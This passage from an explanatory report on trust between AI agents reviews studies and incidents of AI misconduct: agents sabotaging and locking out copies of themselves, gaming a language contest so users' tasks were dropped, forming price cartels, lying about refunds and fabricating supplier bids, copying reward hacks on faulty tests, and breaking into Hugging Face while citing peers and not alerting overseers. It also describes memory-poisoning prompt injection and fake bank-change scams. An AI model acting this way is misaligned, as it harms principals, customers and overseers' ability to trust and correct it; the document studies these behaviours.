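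The researchers built trust in three ways. In the first, the agent seeking trust had a friendly live conversation with the other agent for three rounds. In the second, the researchers inserted a friendly conversation they had written. In the third, they changed the trusting agent's instructions to describe an existing relationship, such as a long collaboration, and tested this with and without the live conversation.

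They also had three measures of trust:

- **A questionnaire.** The trusting agent answered 18 questions from a scale that psychologists designed for close relationships, such as whether it could be sure that its partner would never let it down.
- **Investment games.** The agent decided how much of a budget to hand to its partner, which would typically receive a multiple of the sum and could return some of it. The budgets ran from about $10 to $100,000.
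- **Persuasion.** The partner argued against the answer that the agent would normally give to a disputed question, such as whether the moon has an atmosphere. The arguments were the same with and without a friendly history, so any extra persuasion came from the relationship.

Friendly conversation made GPT-4o and Gemini express much more trust in their partners. In the investment games, the three methods helped mainly with Gemini, and DeepSeek invested less after friendly conversation when the stakes were high. All three methods made the models easier to persuade. DeepSeek was especially easy to persuade after a friendly conversation, but its questionnaire answers hardly changed, so the questionnaire alone would not have revealed this danger.

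Buyl and colleagues then ranked the different versions of each method by how much they raised each measure. The rankings agreed closely within one kind of measure, for example between the two sets of persuasion questions. Correlations between different kinds of measure ranged from weak to strongly negative. Combining live conversation with trusting instructions ranked first for persuasion and last for investment. Buyl and colleagues suspect that the high questionnaire scores came mainly from sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell people what they seem to want to hear.

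These correlations compare ways of building trust, so they don't show that a model that expresses more trust will generally act less trustingly. Persuasion is also a debatable measure of trust, since an agent may change its answer because the argument is good or because it is sycophantic. More importantly, the partners had done nothing to earn trust. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how easily someone can fake a relationship than of whether two agents could build a real one.

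Newer studies use other methods and do not repeat these experiments. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five agents negotiated a series of deals while one of them secretly tried to prevent agreement. After each negotiation, the agents scored one another and carried only these scores into the next one. The scores accurately identified the saboteur within a few games, but the agents failed to act on them reliably without guidance. The scores reliably helped the agents reach more deals, by up to 23 percentage points, only when the agents were also told how to use them.

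Operators would be wise to measure trust by counting checks, as Chen does, instead of asking for opinions. The record of which deliveries a manufacturer's buying agent tested is better evidence of how far it trusts the supplier than the agent's own answer. But the record can't show whether a party relied on a commitment or made a bet, which is what Cohen wanted to learn from interviews.

### How an opponent exploits a relationship

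Granovetter knew that personal trust creates more opportunity to cheat. Confidence tricksters imitate a relationship, sometimes for a long time, and an embezzler needs an employer's trust before he can get at the accounts. The time this takes gives people some protection, but a language model can produce warmth immediately and keep up ten thousand friendships at once. Buyl and colleagues also found that the model needed no instructions on how to be friendly, since a minimal prompt worked about as well as elaborate ones. If honest and dishonest agents are equally charming, charm should not change the buying agent's estimate of p.

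An opponent can also fake a shared history. An agent's memory is often just text that it reads before acting, so anyone who can write to that text can make a stranger look like a trusted partner. A prompt injection in one message might persuade the buying agent to save a false note that the supplier refunded a bad batch in March, which the agent would then read before every later deal. An opponent could also delete the memory of a fraud. The agent can protect itself by checking important memories against the signed messages that both sides keep. These can show whether the supplier promised or acknowledged a refund, but they can't prove that it acted out of goodwill.

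An operator can sell an agent together with its memory and account, and the new owner can then abuse the trust that the agent's real history has earned. Unlike a rating, the memory shows how each customer thinks, including which ones have stopped inspecting their orders. Suppose forty customers of a supplier agent have stopped. An honest bidder for the agent might expect ten more orders from each customer at a profit of 10 per order, or 4,000 in total. A dishonest bidder who would gain 100 on every bad order, and could deliver three to each customer before anyone noticed, would make 12,000. The dishonest bidder can therefore outbid the honest one, so trusted histories that are for sale will tend to go to those who mean to abuse them.

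Even without a sale, a trustor may stay loyal after the evidence has changed. If the buying agent estimates p with the beta formula and remembers fifty good deliveries, its estimate falls below 0.8 only after twelve bad ones. At 80 each, those bad deliveries cost the manufacturer 960. A forgiving agent would stay loyal longer, because it would explain away some of the failures.

Current models differ in whether a good shared history makes them more lenient after a failure. Chen compared two failures at the start of a relationship with two that followed three good games. By the last few games, Claude Opus 4.6 was aiming a smaller share of its checks at the partner that had failed if the relationship had begun well. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did the opposite, as though a failure were worse coming from a proven partner. Each condition had only ten runs, so the differences between models are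 tentative. In one of Chu and Huang's scenarios, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 demanded more protection than they needed from a partner that had just succeeded. However, these partners did not try to charm the models, which a dishonest partner would do.

Forgiveness is still sometimes useful, but it should depend on the cause. If a supplier delivers late during a storm, that is little reason to expect the next delivery to be late, but two odd defects just after the supplier changes owners are a reason to set aside its past record and start a new one.

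### What engineers can build and what agents would only imitate

Engineers can build the memory that relational trust requires. Each firm can store the signed history outside its agent, so that restoring the agent from a backup doesn't erase it, and can record what the other side did separately from what it said about itself. Engineers can also provide continuity by making the firm the party to the relationship, much as companies keep customers when their salespeople leave. The supplier's agent would check the firm's open promises before making new ones, and only one copy of the agent could have authority over each promise. The firm would announce any change of model or owner.

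It is also easy to program behavior that looks like personal trust. An operator can tell the buying agent to inspect only one order in ten from a supplier that has proved reliable, to overlook a first late delivery, and to judge the relationship over a year. An agent that follows these rules acts like a trusting partner, and the rules may save money. But the operator chose them by calculation and can withdraw them at any time.

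As far as anyone can now show, agents would only imitate special regard for one partner. A supplier's agent can write that it values an old friendship, and it will write the same to a buyer it met a minute ago if instructed to. Its operator can also transfer the friendship to another model by copying a file. These facts don't rule out something in the agent that corresponds to loyalty, but they mean its friendly messages are no evidence of it.

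Resisting a tempting exception falls somewhere in between. A developer can try to train a model to keep promises even when breaking them would be to its advantage, and if this succeeds, the agent really will keep them. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, that would be integrity, since it does not depend on who the partner is. The manufacturer would get its furnace in September because of the agent's training, and a stranger given the same promise would have got the furnace too.

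## How well current AI agents judge whom to believe

The buying agent can't see whether training has made the supplier's agent honest, so it has to decide whether to believe what that agent says. An operator can set rules, such as a list of approved suppliers, but rules can't cover every message. In its August 2026 study of multiagent systems, Anthropic tested how Claude models decide whom to trust when nobody has told them.

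### A listener and four scouts

In one experiment, a listener agent made ten to fifteen decisions about a situation it could not observe, such as which of two routes to take. Four scripted scouts supplied all its information. Each reported on part of the situation, and the parts overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered to the decision. Nobody warned the listener that a source might be unreliable, but it could find out because a false report would eventually contradict an honest one.

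Anthropic compared the models with two simple policies. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports, even when they conflict. "Learn who lies" drops the liar's reports once they have contradicted two other scouts. For example, traffic might move at 50 km/h on the north road and 45 on the south road. Two scouts report 50 for the north road and the liar reports 20. The average is 40, so a listener that trusts everyone takes the south road. A listener that has already caught the liar ignores the 20 and takes the north road.

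Listeners chose worse routes as the liar lied more often. Mythos 5, from Anthropic's most capable line of models, stayed near 85% correct, while models from the smaller Sonnet line fell to as low as 62%. Anthropic also compared each model's score with the scores from two policies, trusting everyone and learning who lies, and measured how much of the gap between them the model closed. If the first policy scored 60% and the second 90%, for example, a model that scored 84% would have closed four fifths of the gap. Newer models closed more of it in all four scenarios.

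This liar was easier to catch than a swindler in an open market would be, because it did not build up a good record first, argue when challenged or have accomplices. A swindler could run two false scouts that tell the same lie, and a listener that drops any scout that contradicts two others would then drop the honest one.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how much money each mistake loses. Suppose a dishonest source lies about one order in ten, and that order is ten times the usual size. The buying agent is right 90% of the time, but it gains 180 on the nine honest orders and loses 800 on the other. Mythos 5's 85% accuracy therefore doesn't predict how it would do in a market. The low scores are more informative, because a model that a crude liar can mislead will probably do no better against a careful one.

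Anthropic reports that every model it tested understood in the abstract that sources have their own incentives, but lacked "a disposition to act on that knowledge without prompting". Sarker and colleagues' agents similarly identified a saboteur but often failed to act on what they had found. An operator might therefore help by warning its agent that some sources lie, though another of Anthropic's experiments suggests that a warning could do harm if it makes the agent doubt everyone.

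### A group in which one member knows better

Psychologists use "hidden profile" tasks to study how groups of people share information. Everyone in the group knows facts that favor the wrong choice, but only individual members know the facts that should change the decision. For instance, four agents might all know that a supplier is cheap, prompt and certified, but only one knows that it has switched to a weaker alloy.

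Anthropic gave such tasks to groups of four agents running on the same model. The agents discussed two options in scenarios such as hiring, investment and buying property, then voted for one. A group succeeded if most of its members voted for the better option. Over 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 succeeded about 85% of the time, while groups of the other models succeeded 17% to 36% of the time.

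A single agent that had all the facts was right almost every time, so the facts were not hard to interpret. The weakest groups did worse than chance, since four agents that each voted by coin toss would have given the better option at least three votes in 31% of episodes.

A group can fail because the member with the decisive fact never mentions it, or stops pressing it once the others agree among themselves. It can also fail because the member speaks up and the others give the fact too little weight. Only this last failure is one of trust, and a final vote doesn't show which one occurred. An operator therefore can't tell from the low scores how much of the problem would disappear if its agents trusted one another more.

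These groups also differed from a market in two ways. All four members had the same goal, to find the right answer, whereas a market agent that warns against a supplier may work for that supplier's competitor. All four also ran on the same model, so they probably had similar tendencies about when to speak up and when to give in. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time. A group of different models might include one that keeps raising an unpopular fact, but also one that gives in sooner.

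### Why general suspicion does not help

One simple way to make an agent more skeptical is to have it believe a claim only when a second source confirms it. This rule blocks most of the scouts' lies, because no honest scout will confirm them, but it also blocks the decisive fact in the hidden-profile task, because only one member knows it. Relaxing the rule lets both the fact and the lies through. Anthropic concludes that no single setting for trust can fix both problems.

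In both tasks, the agent may hear one source disagree with three others. To respond well, it has to consider whether those three would have known if the lone source's claim were true.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a supplier has changed its alloy, and one agent reports that it has. This agent reports nine in ten real changes, and when there has been no change, it reports one by mistake one time in twenty. By Bayes' rule, its report raises the probability of a change from 10% to 67%. What the other three agents add depends on what they have examined:

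- **They tested the metal.** If each would notice a real change four times in five and never raises a false alarm, their three denials reduce the probability to under 2%. The buying agent can ignore the report.
- **They only compared prices and delivery dates.** Their silence about the alloy is no evidence, so the probability stays at 67% and the buying agent should decline the order.

An agent that only counts opinions will make the same decision in both cases and be wrong in one of them. People often rely on institutions to draw this distinction. Anthropic gives the example of courts, which discount the testimony of interested parties but protect a lone witness.

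Anthropic argued for this trade-off but did not test it. A test would have required making the same model more skeptical and running both tasks again. Mythos 5 did best on both tasks, so a model with better judgment can improve at one without getting worse at the other. The trade-off applies to a model that can't tell the two situations apart.

Some of the models in Chu and Huang's experiments were already too cautious, so it isn't safe to assume that current models need more suspicion. An operator would have to measure whether its own agent trusts too much or too little before trying to correct it.

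### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Agents can also misjudge one another's intentions. Anthropic had seen this in real use and based an experiment on it. Three copies of a model shared a server that ran a Python program. Each was told to rewrite the program in a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The researchers watched for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times per model.

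The agents were all following legitimate but incompatible instructions, and none had set out to harm the others. Yet every model tested soon assumed that the other copies were obstructing it on purpose. The copies then sabotaged one another's work while protecting their own, and became more aggressive as the conflict went on. Some disguised what they were doing or locked the others out of the server.

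The researchers sorted the runs by how they ended. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and in a truce if all three agreed on a way to settle the matter. The rest never settled. Mythos 5 reached a truce most often, in 98% of its runs, followed by Sonnet 5. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models usually settled within two hours.

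Agents reached the truces when they realized that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. Many then apologized, removed the harmful code they had written and asked a human to decide. They could have avoided much of the damage by asking one another at the start what they had been told to do.

In some runs, one copy of Mythos 5 won by force, then gave back what it had taken and agreed to a truce, so a high truce rate doesn't mean that a model was trusting from the beginning. Anthropic warns that more capable models are not necessarily more cooperative and can take forceful action faster.

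The agents' users might not welcome every truce either. In several runs, copies of Mythos 5 held a contest to see which programming language performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favor Rust. When it won, the losers gave up the tasks their users had set.

This experiment is closer to a team inside one company than to a market, where separate firms seldom control the same server. Each agent also faced copies of itself. A single agent can prevent a truce by refusing it, so Mythos 5's success with its own copies doesn't show that it could reach a truce with Opus 4.6 or another company's model. In a market, some opponents really are hostile, and an agent that stands down too readily would let them win.

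### What developers ask of their models

Developers have begun to write down how their models should treat other agents. The fullest guidance is in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behavior Anthropic wants Claude to have. It distinguishes Claude's principals, the parties Claude takes instructions from, from everyone else. Claude should be courteous to a "non-principal agent", such as one negotiating for the other side, as long as that agent is courteous in return, but Claude does not have to follow its instructions. If it becomes clear that the agent is adversarial or has bad intentions, Claude can treat it with suspicion.

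Anthropic also says that when one copy of Claude directs others as subagents, it acts as their principal, so they should generally follow its instructions. The directing copy should treat whatever they send back as information, even if it is worded as a command. Similarly, if a supplier's agent writes "pay in advance", a Claude buying agent should take this as information that the supplier wants early payment, then decide according to its own principal's instructions.

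OpenAI makes a similar distinction. Its *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the core of its guidance as a "chain of command" for deciding which instructions apply. *On OpenAI’s Model Spec*, a commentary on the 2024 version, gives the order as platform, developer, user and tool, and quotes a rule that instructions inside quoted text, attachments and tool outputs are only information by default.

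Microsoft has published a 37-page draft code of conduct for its own models, which aims to keep humans in control (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Microsoft intends the code to guide model development from 2027, so it can't yet explain how any current agent behaves.

The rules from Anthropic and OpenAI deal mainly with whom an agent should obey. They help less in deciding whom to believe, because a lie about an alloy contains no instruction for the agent to refuse. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people by deceit. An attacker might tell the buying agent that the supplier has changed banks and give a new account number. If the agent believes this, it will send the money to the attacker while trying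 to follow its principal's instruction to pay the supplier.

Anthropic says Claude might reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and should be skeptical of unreliable websites. A stranger's agent fits neither description. Claude should also doubt unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. It can be less wary of a message that claims, even falsely, to come from its operator if the message only asks for more caution, since obeying would usually do little harm. But in a market, a competitor could exploit this leniency by warning the buying agent away from an honest supplier.

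The advice to become suspicious once ill intent is clear would have helped in the server conflict, where the agents assumed hostility without good evidence. It would help less against the lying scout, because the listener may make several bad decisions before the lies become clear. *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better* argues that the document hardly considers communication between agents. That is somewhat harsh, since the constitution has passages on negotiation and subagents, but Anthropic expects to provide more detailed guidance.

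Models do not always act as their developers ask. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports that the nonprofit Meridian Labs and the UK AI Security Institute ran 346 test scenarios on the model. In a light review of the results, they found one clear case of seriously concerning behavior related to AI safety measures. In that case, the model had followed instructions from another AI system rather than acting on its own initiative.

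### Training agents to be guarded

A developer can also train a model to resist dishonest agents. Anthropic trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in robustness against adversarial agents, but found that this training had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty", so it left the training out of Opus 4.8. The newer model did not show the same misbehavior in a simulated business, but swindlers fooled it more easily and it negotiated worse deals.

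The simulation was Vending-Bench 2, by the AI testing company Andon Labs. A model starts with $500, runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, and is scored on the money it has left at the end. It finds suppliers, bargains with them by email, manages its stock and sets prices. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, some suppliers are adversarial, some deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds.

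Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives more detail about how the two models behaved, including in a version of the game where several agents compete.

| | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Training against adversarial agents | Included | Removed |
| Final balance at maximum reasoning effort | $10,937 | $2,992 |
| Final balance at high reasoning effort | $7,971 | $5,787 |
| Money sent to fraudulent suppliers | Much less | About 30 times as much |
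| Prices negotiated with suppliers | About half those of Opus 4.8 | About twice those of Opus 4.7 |
| Deception, such as lying about refunds | Found | Not found |
| Price cartels | Found | Found, but less often |

In one run, Opus 4.8 sent more than $9,000 to a supplier for a "membership". But the missing training may not explain the whole drop in profit. At maximum effort, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens (units of text) as Opus 4.7, so it had to condense its memory more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that it lost important information as a result. At high effort, Opus 4.8 condensed its memory less often and earned nearly twice as much as at maximum effort, but it still finished behind Opus 4.7.

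Guarded training is less clearly linked to cartels than to lying. Anthropic named dishonesty as an effect of the training, while the reports of cartels come from Andon Labs. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices without the training, so the training can't be the only cause.

Removing the training may also have affected other defenses. Anthropic found Opus 4.8 somewhat more vulnerable than Opus 4.7 to prompt injection, though additional safeguards closed the gap in practice. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on the system card, suggests the missing training is the likely reason. The two models probably differed in other ways too, so settling this would require comparing models that differ only in that training.

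Training an agent to be guarded might also lead it to lie, because both habits can increase profit. An agent rewarded for how much money it has left can earn that reward by spotting a false invoice or by inventing a rival bid to push down a supplier's price. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) similarly argues that models misbehave when their training rewards it, then find ways to justify this to themselves.

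The absence of lies is also limited evidence that Opus 4.8 was more honest by disposition. Andon Labs found that when Opus 4.8 turned down an unethical plan, it seemed to do so to avoid the consequences, whereas the older Sonnet 4.5 often gave ethical reasons. Opus 4.8 also often recognized that it was in a simulation, so it might behave differently where it expected no punishment or thought real people could be hurt.

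Some of the deception returned in later models. Andon Labs described Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 as a step back toward the earlier models. Two months later, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported that Opus 5 reached a record average balance of $11,182 while fabricating supplier bids. Epoch AI reports that Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, far more than Opus 5 did.

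A buying agent can be guarded without being dishonest. It can refuse to pay for a "membership", ask for references and hold back payment until it has tested the goods. Anthropic says it is working on training that would improve business skills while keeping the model's behavior ethical. One way would be to reward an agent for checking suppliers' claims but not for profits it earns through false claims of its own. The trainers would need a reliable way to detect the agent's lies, since otherwise it could learn to hide them.

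## When trust between agents harms the people they act for

Trust can do harm even when nobody betrays it. Gambetta (2000), in *Mafia*, describes places such as southern Italy where people neither cooperate nor compete, even when doing so would benefit them all. A cartel is a simple case of competitors cooperating too well. Its members rely on one another to keep prices high, so customers pay more when the members are more reliable.

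Baier argued in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that exploitation and conspiracy thrive on trust, just as justice and fellowship do. In her Tanner Lectures of 1991, she imagined a death squad whose members are wholly trustworthy coworkers. She concluded that anyone examining a trusting relationship should first ask what it helps the parties do.

### Trusting on a principal's behalf

If an AI agent buying parts for a manufacturer trusts a supplier and skips an inspection, the manufacturer bears the loss if the parts are bad. The agent therefore needs the manufacturer's permission to take that risk, as well as a good reason to trust the supplier.

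Baier describes trust as leaving something valuable in another's care and giving them some discretion over how to look after it. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, however good her intentions, because the parents didn't leave that decision to her. Similarly, a manufacturer that lets its agent choose among suppliers has not permitted it to show a favorite supplier the other bids.

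Agents can also be too generous to each other. Suppose the two agents get on well and agree to split every disputed sum of 50 equally. If the manufacturer is in the right four times in five, a fair tribunal would award it 40 on average, so accepting 25 costs it 15 per dispute. Splitting is better for the manufacturer only if going to the tribunal would cost it more than 15. The losers of the programming-language contest in Anthropic's server experiment likewise harmed their users by keeping their word to one another.

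### Collusion in a pricing game

In the same study, Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a Bertrand pricing game, a standard economic model in which sellers of the same product each set a price. If customers buy from the cheapest seller, any seller charging more than its costs risks losing them to a rival that charges a cent less, so competition should push the price down to cost. Each agent paid a wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximize its own profit.

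When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic then removed all direct communication, the agents still colluded by matching one another's prices to the penny on a public listings board.

Sellers are colluding when their shared price stays above cost because none of them undercuts it. Each is trusting the others not to charge less and take its customers. Equal prices alone don't prove collusion, because sellers that compete fully also end up charging the same price, 10.

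The repeated-dealing condition explains why this trust can be well placed. Suppose three sellers equally share a cartel profit of 120 per round. A seller that undercuts the others takes nearly the whole 120, gaining about 80 once, but loses its 40 in every later round if the others respond by cutting prices to cost. Colluding pays if each seller weights the next round at least 0.67 times as heavily as the current one. With eight sellers, each share falls to 15 and the threshold rises to 0.875. A larger cartel is therefore harder to sustain, but eight agents that expect to meet every day could easily sustain one.

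Lasting identities, good memories and public records keep suppliers honest by helping the buying agent punish a cheat. They also help suppliers punish a rival for cutting its price. If the buying agent asks eight suppliers for quotes and they all name 15, it may conclude that 15 is the fair price.

The sellers' principals don't necessarily benefit either. Agreeing on prices with competitors is illegal in many countries, so an agent that does so exposes its firm to fines the firm may never have chosen to risk. Banning private channels would remove the explicit agreements but not the price matching. Anthropic expects agents in real markets to behave less alike than those in its experiments, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude, so a mixed market might be more competitive.

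### How cheating spreads through a team

Agents can also follow one another in breaking their principal's rules. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six commercial models. Vaid preregistered the experiments, fixing their design and predictions in advance. Most of the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

Each agent had to write a program and could run a set of tests on it. One faulty test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their programs to the tests and told them to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. An agent cheated if it made its program pass the faulty test, for example by writing in the wrong answer for that one input.

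Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of everyone's programs from the previous round. An automatic check marked programs that passed the tests as accepted. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Later experiments changed one thing at a time:

| Change | Share cheating before | Share cheating after |
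|---|---|---|
| One accepted cheat in the record, GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% |
| One accepted cheat in the record, GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| One accepted cheat in the record, GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% |
| A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| One honest warning in the team chat, with the cheat unlabeled | 76% | 15% |
| A second honest warning | 15% | 3% |

Luna's 44% cheating rate before it saw any cheat looks high for a model that rarely cheated alone. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that programs were accepted if they passed the visible tests. Of 68 single agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, while only 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it.

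An accepted cheat seems to spread both because other agents take the label as permission and because they learn from the cheat how to pass. Agents copied an accepted cheat much more often than the same cheat with a different label, but most also copied it when it was recorded as having failed. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. Trust in a particular teammate may have only a small effect. Agents copied a teammate's cheat somewhat more often than one presented as their own earlier attempt, but in another experiment it made no difference whether a cheat came from an accepted teammate or from nobody in particular.

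Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each network with one planted cheater. Each agent saw its six neighbors' programs, without labels. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Some of that gap could exist because agents are more likely to cheat on some problems than on others. In a separate experiment, seeing honest agents fail also raised cheating, from 0% to 14%. The clearest evidence of copying therefore comes from the teams, where Vaid controlled what each agent saw.

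The habit lasted in some settings but not in others. When agents received a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. But the rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, and in the networks, all 3,055 agents that worked on a second problem followed the rule.

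Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But it was the only Anthropic model in the experiments, and Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only programming problems. A comparable case in purchasing would be a shared log showing that other buying agents had skipped a required metal test and still had their orders approved.

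### Deference to peers

In 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents showed similar reasoning outside the laboratory. While taking a cybersecurity test, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes one agent that recognized the attack was outside the intended scope but decided to continue, citing the impossible task and "peers doing it". Of roughly 1,200 agents, only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

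Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, reports that OpenAI believes its training of subagents played an important role in this. The training teaches agents to work for an orchestrator, an agent that hands out tasks, and OpenAI thinks it encouraged them to defer to other agents. An orchestrator normally passes on work that a principal wants done. A peer that suggests breaking into another company has no such authority, so agents should not defer to it as they would to an orchestrator.

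The peers may have given the agents an excuse to cheat more than a motive. Anderson points out that the agents probably wouldn't have found the group's hidden message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had also turned off its monitoring for the test and used models that were less likely to refuse cybersecurity tasks. The incident therefore doesn't show how often agents would follow their peers in ordinary use.

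### Why copies are poor checks on one another

The behavior of other agents is an especially misleading guide when they are copies of the same model. An agent that sees 200 copies take a shortcut may count 200 separate judgments in favor of the shortcut, even though they all come from the same tendency in the model.

Anthropic's study contains several examples of copies making the same choice. When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to create something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer, which draws realistic images, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures that they could have warned one another about. In another experiment, agents sharing a system with limited capacity all tried to get their jobs accepted by sending up to 30 requests a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

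Copies that make the same choices are also likely to miss the same faults. Suppose the manufacturer has three reviewers, each of which misses 10% of faulty batches. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss a faulty batch is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, so they let through one in every 1,000 faulty batches. If they all miss the same 10%, they let through 100 in every 1,000, as many as a single reviewer would.

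Even partial overlap removes most of the benefit. If half of each reviewer's misses are faults that none of the three can detect, and the other misses are independent, the three together let through about 50 in 1,000, and adding a fourth copy would hardly change that.

The buying agent can lose a lot by mistaking copies for independent reviewers. Suppose 60% of batches are good and the reviewers never reject a good one. Three approvals mean a 99.9% chance that the batch is good if the reviewers are independent, but only about 94% if they all miss the same bad batches. On an order that could gain 20 or lose 1,980, the buying agent needs a 99% chance to break even. If it treats the copies as independent, it will accept an order that loses 105 on average.

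A dishonest supplier can make matters worse by choosing a fault from the shared 10%. If it has access to the same model, it can try different defects until it finds one the model misses. A copy may also favor work that resembles its own, since it would have made the same choices.

But a copy can still be a useful reviewer. The reviewer that rejected 171 of 172 cheats for Vaid ran on the same model as the workers. Those cheats left visible signs in the code, such as an answer hard-coded for one test. A copy is less likely to catch a mistake caused by a misunderstanding it shares with the worker.

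Giving copies different jobs may reduce the overlap. When Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to look for security flaws in software, agents working separately on assigned parts of the code found 21, and a coordinated group found 266. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets. Much of the difference arose because about half of the flaws the group found were outside the code that Anthropic had assigned to the separate agents.

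Anderson recommends that a monitor always be a different model from the agents it watches, ideally from a different family. Different models can still share blind spots, because their developers train them on much of the same text. An operator can check for these by planting known faults and comparing which ones each model misses.

### How much deference a team needs

A team whose members questioned everything would get little done. If each agent in a team of 1,000 checked every other agent's work once, the team would make 999,000 checks.

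*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how a team of one lead agent and 999 helpers repeated Anthropic's computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The lead divided the work among the helpers, who were instructed to expect work from it and to check with it if a task was unclear. The team finished in 28.7 hours, compared with eleven days for the first proof, and used a third as many output tokens. Early attempts at the first proof had failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively.

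This is good evidence that large teams can work with a lot of deference, but not that the hierarchy made this one succeed. The team used a newer model than the first project did and started with 47 results from that project. In another Anthropic experiment, groups of agents built a fantasy game. Putting one agent in charge as chief executive made little difference, and the games were bad either way.

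The helpers also deferred to the lead only about what to work on. A program checked each proof before the team could count a statement as done, so no helper had to take another's word that a proof was correct. Separate safeguards examined every command before it ran. Vaid's agents also had an automatic check, but it was faulty and rewarded the wrong answer. Agents can safely build on accepted work only if the check behind it is sound.

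Few business tasks can be checked as well as proofs can, so a purchasing team would depend far more on judgment. Its members could let a lead decide which supplier each of them approaches. But they should run the metal test even if their colleagues skip it, since only the manufacturer can waive it.

Deferring to a peer that urges caution is usually less risky. If an agent stops because of a mistaken warning, its principal loses some time, while an agent that copies a cheat may do damage that is hard to undo. Vaid found that warnings worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat was unlabeled, compared with 82% when it was marked as accepted.

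### Would everyone affected accept it?

Baier proposed testing whether a trusting relationship is morally decent by asking whether it could survive each side's learning what the other relies on. If a wife learned that her husband was relying on her fear of his revenge, for example, she would look for ways to make herself less vulnerable to him. Learning that he relied on her love for their children would do no harm. A supplier that counts on the buying agent never to test the alloy also fails, because the agent would start testing as soon as it knew.

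A cartel can pass Baier's test. Each seller knows that the others rely on its wish for high prices, and this knowledge strengthens the cartel. Baier admitted that her test covers only two parties at a time and leaves out the network of relationships around them. For AI agents, the test has to be whether the people they act for, and anyone else their dealings affect, would accept the reliance if they could see it.

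| Reliance | The principals | Affected outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers' agents count on one another not to cut prices | Might accept it, unless they fear a fine | Customers would object |
| Coding agents treat a teammate's accepted cheat as permission | Would object, having forbidden it | Users of the program would object |
| Helpers take their assignments from a lead agent | Would accept it | Would have no reason to object if the work is harmless |
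| A buying agent tests one batch in ten from a proven supplier | Would accept it if it saves money | Would object if a bad part could injure them |

In the last case, the manufacturer can reasonably decide how many brackets to test if they will hold up bookshelves. But if they will hold up balconies, the people on the balconies bear much of the risk, and testing one batch in ten may not be enough even though both firms are content with it.

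An outsider's objection should count as a reason to stop when people face deception or danger, or lose a protection they are entitled to, such as competition between sellers. A rival supplier's wish that the buying agent were less loyal isn't such a reason, because losing an order to a better supplier doesn't wrong the rival. The test also doesn't require the parties to reveal everything. The supplier can know that the buying agent tests one batch in ten without knowing which one. Baier likewise accepted that some fear has a proper place in relations with the police, and that people can trust intelligence officers without knowing everything those officers know.

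Agents may not be the right ones to apply the test. The agent that kept attacking Hugging Face had already recognized that the attack was outside its task, so asking it whether others would approve might not have stopped it. Copies of an agent would also tend to give the same wrong answer. An operator can instead decide in advance which kinds of reliance are acceptable and require its agents to report any others before acting on them. But an operator whose agent has joined a cartel might welcome such a report and keep quiet, so customers also need an auditor or regulator with access to the sellers' records.

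## What verification can and cannot establish about an agent

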